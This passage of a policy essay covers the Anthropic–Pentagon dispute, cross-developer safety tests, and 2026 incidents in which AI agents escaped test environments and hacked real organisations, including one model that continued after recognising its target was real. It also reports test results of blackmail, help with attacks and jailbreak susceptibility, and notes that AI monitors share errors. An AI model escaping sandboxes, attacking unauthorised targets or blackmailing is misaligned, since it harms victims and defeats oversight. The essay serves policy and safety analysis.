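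Researchers could compare how long people use these services under each law and how often they seek help in a crisis. The comparison would be difficult, because Chinese and Californian users differ in many other ways. Companies may also alter the comparison by withdrawing services. The *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable customised human-like agents before the Chinese rules took effect. That would show that the rules were burdensome, but not whether a two-hour reminder helps anyone. To find that out, regulators would need to require companies in both countries to record the same outcomes and share them with independent researchers.

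The Chinese rules also weaken the argument that American developers face unregulated competitors. Beijing was willing to restrict popular products from two of its largest AI companies while trying to catch up with America. But its strictness about content and emotional dependence does not show that it would make a similar sacrifice to prevent a biological or cyber catastrophe.

Policy experiments also work best when their failures stay local. If China's limits on companion chatbots turn out to be too strict, Americans can learn from the result without suffering from it. If either country is too lax about a model that helps someone make a contagious virus, people in both countries may suffer before anyone has compared the results.

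## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and its rivals' response

On 27 February 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude models after the company refused to let the military use them for two purposes. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified military work the same day. A supplier's refusal to sell may change little if the customer can buy from a competitor.

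### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards of up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to AFN's *Минобороны США выделило $200 млн американским ИИ-стартапам*. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

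In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous lethal weapons and surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei explained in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude could not yet run lethal weapons reliably on its own. Anthropic also believed that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

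A later test supported the point about reliability. In November 2026 Vals AI, a model evaluation firm, showed leading models satellite photographs of a school beside a military compound in Iran and asked them to identify military targets. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of its responses, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. OpenAI's three models never did, so what Anthropic knew about its own model's faults did not necessarily apply to OpenAI's models.

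On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were understandable, but that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would either exclude the company as a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile because they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

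At 3:47 p.m. that day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

### The case for letting the government decide

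Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, put the argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what the technology will do.

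Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing an incoming missile cannot wait for Anthropic to answer the phone. Amodei also cannot be voted out, unlike a president.

This is a good argument for choosing another supplier. Amodei had agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another company. But the argument does not justify making a contractor stop using Claude for its payroll.

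It also assumes that elected officials have decided which uses are lawful. If Congress has never considered what AI can learn from millions of purchased location records, then "all lawful uses" leaves the decision to the officials who want to use the records. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's two limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, and the dispute was mainly about who could set them.

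### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in California and Washington because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled most of them unlawful on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it.

The lawsuit revealed facts that the public would probably not have learned otherwise. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. But Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new model first. Two days after writing the memo, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

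The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, whereas the law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions.

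The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it.

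The ruling matters to other developers because they also train their models to refuse some requests. Seventeen former national security officials warned the court that no company could promise to develop its products safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

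### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes extracts from its contract. OpenAI claimed that the contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. OpenAI published the first extracts on 28 February and added wording on surveillance on 2 March.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
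| General permission | Listed uses; later offered everything except two | "All lawful purposes" |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data, "consistent with applicable laws" |
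| Intelligence agencies | Already using Claude | The Pentagon's own, such as the NSA, need a new agreement |
| Enforcement | By contract only; Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safeguards and security-cleared staff |

OpenAI's limit on weapons is narrower than Anthropic's. If Pentagon policy let a certain type of drone choose its targets without human approval, Anthropic's terms would still forbid Claude from directing it, but OpenAI's clause would not apply. OpenAI says later changes in policy cannot weaken the limit because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. But the published text gives a date only for the directive on testing weapons, and the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date.

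OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which the contract does not allow. This reassurance is incomplete, because a model in a data centre could pick targets from satellite photographs and send the list to a weapon.

The March additions closed a gap on surveillance. The first version prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and did not mention data that an agency could legally buy. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the original wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar. But the new clauses cover only intentional or deliberate surveillance. If an analyst asks about one foreign suspect and the model also assembles files on 3,000 Americans who passed through the same airport, the Pentagon could say it had not meant to monitor them. Anthropic had warned about such unintended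 collection.

OpenAI got a stronger means of enforcement than Anthropic had. It can update its safeguards while the Pentagon is using the model, whereas Anthropic had only a contract and could not see whether the Pentagon was following it. This makes it harder to believe that Michael's stated fear was the reason for the ban, since OpenAI has more power to change a model's behaviour during an operation than Anthropic ever had. Under the appeals court's reasoning, a future defense secretary might treat OpenAI's safeguards as a supply chain risk too.

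Outsiders still cannot check all of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the Pentagon had agreed not to use its services in intelligence agencies such as the NSA, but did not publish the clause. Brad Carson told NBC News he had "reluctantly come to the conclusion that this provision doesn't really exist", according to the San Antonio Observer. Carson's Public First network has taken money from Anthropic, so he is not a neutral critic, but OpenAI could answer him by publishing the clause.

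### Support from rivals and their employees

Sam Altman publicly backed Anthropic's stand hours before he announced his own deal, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. It also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer and to try to settle with Anthropic.

OpenAI took the work anyway. Amodei wrote to his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". His memo is the dispute's clearest case of one developer attacking another's safety claims, but the press report of it is dated 4 March, after OpenAI had announced its new wording.

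The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists no brief filed by OpenAI, Google, xAI or any other frontier developer in its own name in the Washington case up to late August. Four technology trade associations filed in support of Anthropic, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which between them have had OpenAI, Google and Meta as members. In California, trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment.

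Each rival stood to gain from Anthropic's lost contracts but would suffer if the government could punish any supplier this way. Supporting Anthropic through a trade association let them oppose such punishment without openly confronting an important customer.

Employees were more willing to sign their names. Staff of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Thirty-eight people working at major AI companies told the California court that the government's actions could discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse. Townhall reported that almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees also signed a public statement.

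### Whether the objection had any effect

One company's refusal to sell is a much weaker check than one company's disclosure of a fault, because the Pentagon loses access to a technology only if every adequate supplier refuses. If each of four suppliers independently had a 50% chance of refusing, all four would refuse only one time in sixteen.

The Pentagon went ahead with replacing Claude, but slowly. It used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting repeated in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On 20 November Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

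The government was less willing to do without Anthropic's hacking model, Mythos. By April the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using it, and senior White House officials were discussing ways to work with the company. Anthropic had more influence when it offered something the government could not easily buy elsewhere.

The refusal also put pressure on OpenAI. Some ChatGPT users cancelled their accounts and switched to Claude, which became the most popular app in Apple's App Store, according to The Decoder. OpenAI employees publicly questioned the deal. Altman went back to Michael, and they agreed on the new wording within days, although Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had not yet formally signed it. Competition for the Pentagon's business made Anthropic easy to replace, but OpenAI also had to compete for ordinary customers and staff, which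 gave it a reason to improve its terms.

The effect on OpenAI lasted beyond that week. In July it published principles that repeated its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and said it supported legislation on the riskiest military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Without Anthropic's public refusal, OpenAI would have had much less reason to show anyone its contract. But the Pentagon still kept the general permission it had demanded from Anthropic, so the dispute did more to inform the public than to limit the military.

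The government's willingness to punish Anthropic may also affect how openly the next company objects. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. It still raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But Lin had blocked the broadest measures since March, so the listing does not show that a company could survive them. A start-up that earned most of its money from defence contractors might have closed before any judge ruled.

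In June, the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Unlike the loss of a single customer, a suspension interrupts service to customers who have no complaint. Because competitors can offer those customers a replacement the same day, they have a reason to keep quiet unless they expect their own models to be suspended next.

By November the disagreement had widened well beyond the two military uses in dispute in February. Michael complained on CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. On 8 October Anthropic had announced rules against using Claude to build targeting software or to turn drones into weapons. The Pentagon can avoid those rules by using another company's model, but that would not work if a law set the same limits for every supplier. Such a law would also answer Hegseth's complaint that unelected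 executives were making the decision.

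## Whether rival developers find each other's errors

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic became the first leading developers to publish safety tests of each other's models. A year later, four developers admitted that their agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had entered other organisations' computer systems. No competitor exposed these break-ins, though one could have gained from doing so. The companies learned of them from a victim, a shared contractor and searches of their own records, and the public learned of two from journalists.

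### Two companies test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on models the other already sold. Each relaxed some of the filters that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of what its own and OpenAI's models would try to do in difficult situations. One copy of Claude played the user in about 1,250 long conversations, and another scored them, usually with no indication of which model it was grading. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users plan terrorist attacks or make bombs when the test's instructions encouraged it, and in most cases a simple request was enough. OpenAI's o3 generally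 behaved as well as the Claude models or better, but it blackmailed someone in 9% of samples from an invented scenario that gave it the chance. Models from both companies sometimes endorsed the beliefs of a user who seemed delusional, most often Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1.

OpenAI (2025) mainly tested whether Claude followed instructions, resisted tricks and made things up. Both Claude models, like o3, never revealed a secret password. They did less well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and were most vulnerable when a harmful request was reworded as a question about the past. Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the questions likely to provoke false answers, and its accuracy on the rest was still low. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made up more answers.

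Little of this seems to have surprised OpenAI, which wrote that its own tests had already shown the strength of its reasoning models, and that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was working on. The public learned more, because companies rarely disclose that their models will explain how to build a bomb. But by the time the reports came out on 27 August, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which it said had improved on several of these faults.

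Both companies warned against using the results to rank the models. Anthropic's software presented tools to OpenAI's models in an unfamiliar format, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes using them in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI's automatic grader also made errors. In one test, a landlord who disliked babies and disabled people asked what to tell prospective tenants instead of saying so. Claude Sonnet 4 refused and passed. Claude Opus 4 advised the landlord to judge every applicant by lawful criteria such as credit history, and the grader marked this as a failure. Such errors were more common for the Claude models. After checking by hand, OpenAI concluded that these errors explained most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models on that test.

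The choice of tests was a more basic limitation. Anthropic had built its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults, and OpenAI had developed one of its main tests by looking for weaknesses in its own models. Such tests are good at finding the same faults in a rival's models, but they may miss faults that only the rival's models have. The exercise therefore usefully complements ordinary competition, which tends to leave shared faults unaddressed.

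The companies also cooperated on the project. They exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, and each knew that the other was writing a report about it. This discourages unfair criticism but may also discourage harsh criticism. They do not appear to have published a second round. Anthropic had said that it expected such exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing because they took so much organising, and that releasing its tests for anyone to use might achieve more.

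### How the 2026 incidents became public

Hugging Face detected an AI agent in its systems in July 2026, stopped it, and disclosed the attack without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security staff had also noticed unusual activity. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, citing a talk OpenAI gave in August, that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

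Four more cases followed. The Information broke the story about Meta, and questions from *The Wall Street Journal* led Google to confirm its own.

| Developer | What its agents entered | When | Made public | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | July | 16 July; OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic, after searching its records |
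| Meta | One outside company | Not stated | 6 August | The Information, citing unnamed sources |
| Google | Three companies | May | September | *The Wall Street Journal*; Irregular, a testing contractor, had told Google in late July |
| OpenAI | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | 24 September | OpenAI found it; Australia's prime minister announced it |

The Medicare case took the longest to become public after the developer found it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the Australian government released in November at a senator's request. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It waited another 29 days before emailing the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there did not see the message for almost 36 hours, and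 the prime minister's office did not hear of it for nine days.

According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed its part of the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". It found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. Even so, OpenAI knew of a flaw in a government website for those 29 days, while the government, unaware of the flaw, could not fix it.

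### Whether one disclosure led to another

An announcement by OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began on 23 July, two days after the announcement, and reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified all three incidents, which involved six runs. Two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing, and a week later Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

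Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. A company is unlikely to search every transcript without a specific reason, and OpenAI's announcement gave Anthropic such a reason. In a letter to Anthropic published by Rep. Casar's office, the writers noted that the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months. They saw nothing in Anthropic's answers to suggest that its own systems would ever have caught these incidents.

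The discovery then spread through Irregular, which tested models for all four developers. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. Irregular reviewed its logs, found that other customers' models had been involved too, and informed Google within days. Meanwhile, OpenAI searched billions of its own test and training runs and found the Medicare case. It also disclosed that its agents had hacked RubyGems in May. RubyGems distributes code written in the Ruby programming language.

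OpenAI's disclosure therefore prompted at least one rival to look for the same kind of error, and the results of that search helped others find their own errors. This is a benefit of having several developers, but it came more from example than from criticism, since OpenAI had accused nobody. OpenAI had to explain an attack that Hugging Face had already made public, and Anthropic then had to consider how it would look if someone else found a similar case in its records.

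Rivalry did affect how Anthropic described its own incidents. In its report, Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing and then listed several differences between the two companies' incidents, nearly all in Anthropic's favour. For example, OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out of their test environment, whereas Claude had used a connection that someone had left open. Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model. The report did include the most damaging detail, that Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four of its runs after recognising that the target was real. By the end of August, Anthropic no longer believed that the incidents were operational issues alone, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

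Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google, by contrast, told the three companies and the federal authorities but decided against telling the public, because nobody had suffered any damage. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company invites researchers to look for flaws in its systems and rewards those who find them, but the three companies had not invited Gemini to look. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* adds that Google did not regard the incidents as misalignment, because Gemini stopped once it identified the systems as real.

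Google kept quiet about its incident even after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted to similar ones. There is no sign that these three rivals knew about Google's incident, though any of them might have wanted to publicize it. Irregular did know, but Google was its customer. The FRONTIER Act's rule on reporting loss of control would no longer let developers decide whether to disclose such incidents, although Google could have argued that a model that stopped by itself was never out of control.

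### What victims, journalists and evaluators added

Hugging Face is the only known victim that clearly caught an intruder by itself. It is a technology company with its own security team and AI models to help investigate. The Australian government also has security staff, yet its systems did not detect the Medicare breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation would examine why. Victims have the strongest reason to complain, but a small business with weak passwords may never learn that it was breached.

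Journalists did best at exposing errors when a company preferred not to disclose them. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta confirmed its incident after The Information's story appeared. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a model had exploited a flaw in "a third-party service" and blamed a mistake by Irregular. One of The Information's sources had said that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed the other company's internal systems. Meta would not give more detail, according to an NPR interview carried by WUWM (2026). The reporters depended on people who knew about the incident and were willing to talk, so stronger protection for whistleblowers would probably expose more cases like this.

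Outside evaluators found less that was entirely new, but they could check a developer's explanation. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine what its agents had done. In July OpenAI had written that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to a test. METR concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the answers more carefully would not stop agents that were looking for something else. A competitor could not have made this correction without access to OpenAI's records.

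OpenAI decided what the evaluators would examine. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), METR and Redwood's 91-page analysis covered only the events of 7 to 13 July. In its own report, published the same day, OpenAI admitted that it had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) dates these signs to weeks before the attack, so many of them probably fell outside the period the evaluators studied. OpenAI volunteered this information, but the next company may not, so evaluators that a company hires should be able to follow the evidence back as far as it goes.

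Anthropic also planned to have METR review its incidents, with access to all the transcripts. METR would then have seen the internal records of two rivals, neither of which can see the other's. It could notice, for instance, that both had ignored the same kind of warning. But a weakness in METR's methods would affect its reviews of both companies.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for dangerous behaviour by giving it tasks in a fully simulated environment with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment through software they relied on, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The simulation let the institute find this behaviour without waiting for a break-in at a real organisation.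 However, the institute published the result on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra, so customers and competitors could not weigh it before the release.

### A contractor in common

Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks, ran the tests in which Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models broke into other companies. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* links Irregular to a smaller OpenAI incident disclosed on 4 August and reports that the company raised $80 million in September 2025. Irregular was not involved in the Hugging Face attack or, as far as is known, the Medicare one.

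Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the scenario that affected several of its customers. A model had to help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular invented the company's name without noticing that it matched a real internet domain, and the test machines could reach the internet. In a handful of runs, fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, models attacked the real domain, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular's monitoring had trouble distinguishing these attacks because the models were supposed to be attacking something in every run.

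Each developer that used the scenario had a chance to notice the open connection, but apparently nobody did until Anthropic searched its records in July. Anthropic later admitted it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the way the test environment was set up. It had also told Claude there was no internet access, because of what it called a misunderstanding with Irregular. The developers had outsourced the same check to the same company, so one mistake could affect them all.

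Haste may have contributed. Irregular usually delivers results within 48 to 72 hours, although a round of testing involves at least thousands of simulations. Developers racing to release models have little reason to ask for a slower service, and none gains an advantage by using a better contractor if the public never finds out.

Sharing a contractor also made the problem easier to correct. Once Anthropic reported it, Irregular could disable the scenario for everyone and look for other cases. If the four developers had used four different contractors, they would probably not have made the same mistake at the same time, but Google might never have learned about its own. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a better way to contain them.

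Irregular was less helpful to the public. On 7 August it would not say whether the problem had affected other developers (Mercer, 2026, *Irregular Won't Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit*). In its later report, Irregular claimed to have waited for "public comments from all relevant customers", but the report was online by mid-August, weeks before Google confirmed anything. Irregular may not have counted a customer that had decided to say nothing. The report concentrates on the scenario with the unlucky company name, which accounts for only one of Anthropic's three incidents. Irregular says much less about the other two, which took place in different scenarios.

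A contractor that depends on developers for its income can hardly reveal their secrets, and developers would stop sharing information with one that did. A requirement to report such incidents to a regulator would let Irregular protect its customers' trade secrets without hiding their accidents. Other testing companies have not been very critical either. Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, which also tests models before release, told Semafor that a company could follow every best practice and still need new ones.

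### Whether different companies' models make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use AI models to check other models, because people cannot read hundreds of thousands of transcripts. A competitor's model provides an independent check only if it makes different mistakes from the model it is checking.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) tested whether different models make the same errors, using results from more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are designed to be tempting. But the difficulty of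 the questions does not explain why models from the same company had more similar errors than other models did. The larger and more accurate models also made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Simply counting how often two models agree would exaggerate their similarity, because good models agree whenever they are both right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues used a measure that allows for this:

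similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right 81% of the time and will choose the same wrong answer about 0.3% of the time, so they should agree on 81.3% of questions. If they agree on 90% instead, their similarity is about 0.46, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. The researchers' full version of the score also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

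Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for how good those models were. They also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Both studies predate the models of 2026, but their results are consistent with Kohli's more recent finding that nine AI judges were worth only about two independent ones. If a developer uses a rival's best model to check its own, the rival's model may therefore be very competent but still miss many of the errors that the developer's model misses.

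Models from different companies do differ in other respects. Anthropic describes a study that gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI more than 300,000 scenarios in which two principles conflicted, and the models responded very differently to many of them. This does not contradict the other studies, because models can disagree about which principle should take priority and still make the same factual errors.

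Irregular's tests produced a small example of both patterns. Models from several companies mistook the same real business for part of the exercise. Irregular thought this revealed little about any particular model, because most frontier models could have broken into such a poorly protected site. However, Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that the target was real, while Gemini, by Google's account, stopped. This is little evidence, but it suggests that one company's model would have been a poor check on whether another's had the right target, and might have been a better check on whether to continue.

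## Safety promises that depend on what rivals do

A developer can find a serious fault in its own model and release the model anyway, because a competitor would take its customers during the repair. More criticism would not help, since the developer already knows about the fault. To allow for this problem, OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 made some of the promises in their safety frameworks depend on what other companies do. By September 2026 the heads of both companies were saying that the industry should slow down.

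### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms have each built a model with the same dangerous fault. Each can release its model now or delay the release to fix the fault. The table shows one firm's payoff, which combines its profit with its share of any harm.

| | The other firm delays | The other firm releases |
|---|---|---|
| This firm delays | 3 | 0 |
| This firm releases | 4 or 2 | 1 |

If a firm gets 4 by releasing alone, each firm does better by releasing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other delays, and 1 instead of 0 if the other releases. Both therefore release and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both delayed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

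A firm that releases alone might get only 2, perhaps because customers distrust a firm that rushes. Each firm then prefers to delay if the other will. Suppose a firm thinks the other will delay with probability p. It expects 3p from delaying and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from releasing, so it should delay only if p is more than one half. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

The two games need different remedies. If the payoff for releasing alone is 2, evidence that the other firm is careful can be enough. If the payoff is 4, that evidence doesn't help, because a firm that knows its rival will delay can still gain by releasing. A fine of more than 1 on any firm that releases would make delay the better choice in every case.

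A conditional promise might also work. If one firm binds itself to delay for as long as the other does, the other gets 3 by delaying and 1 by not delaying, so it delays. The first firm could then get 4 by breaking its word, so the second needs a way to check on it and hold it to the promise.

### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) extended this reasoning to any number of teams and to degrees of caution. In the model, each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

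Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. The chance of disaster is therefore:

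risk = 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en

The paper has similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, which makes differences in capability fairly important, they give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
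| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity usually raise the risk here. But extra teams can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that skimped on safety. Surprisingly, more information also raises the risk. When everyone's capability is public and enmity is high (e = 1), a leader that is only 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, which leaves a 90% chance of disaster.

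These percentages are not forecasts, because Armstrong and his co-authors assume a single race with one winner, in which precautions always slow a team down and a disaster is equally bad for every team. AI companies instead compete for the same customers year after year, and a company whose model causes an accident may suffer more than its rivals.

The result about information complicates the case for openness. Lindblom's participants need to know about one another's mistakes, but developers in this model take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. An outside evaluator could reduce this danger by reporting whether a company follows its safety rules without revealing how capable its next AI system is.

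### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches a "High" threshold, and also during development for one that reaches a "Critical" threshold.

A section headed "Marginal risk" lets OpenAI change its own requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has produced such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are.

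OpenAI's reason is that a careless release by another developer limits what its own safeguards can achieve. If anyone can get instructions for a weapon from a competitor's model, OpenAI prevents little by refusing to give them. The clause still drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute (Fortune, 2025).

The clause is worrying because it could let the least careful company set the standard for the industry. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor's stop 80%. OpenAI could drop to 81% and still be more protective than that competitor. If every other developer had the same clause, they could all drop to about 81%. Each could truthfully say that its own change added little to the total risk, though together the changes might add a lot.

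The clause also gives OpenAI a reason to examine a rival's safeguards closely and publish what it finds, which competitors seldom do. But OpenAI's reward for finding a fault is permission to relax its own rules, and the rival would still have no obligation to fix it.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

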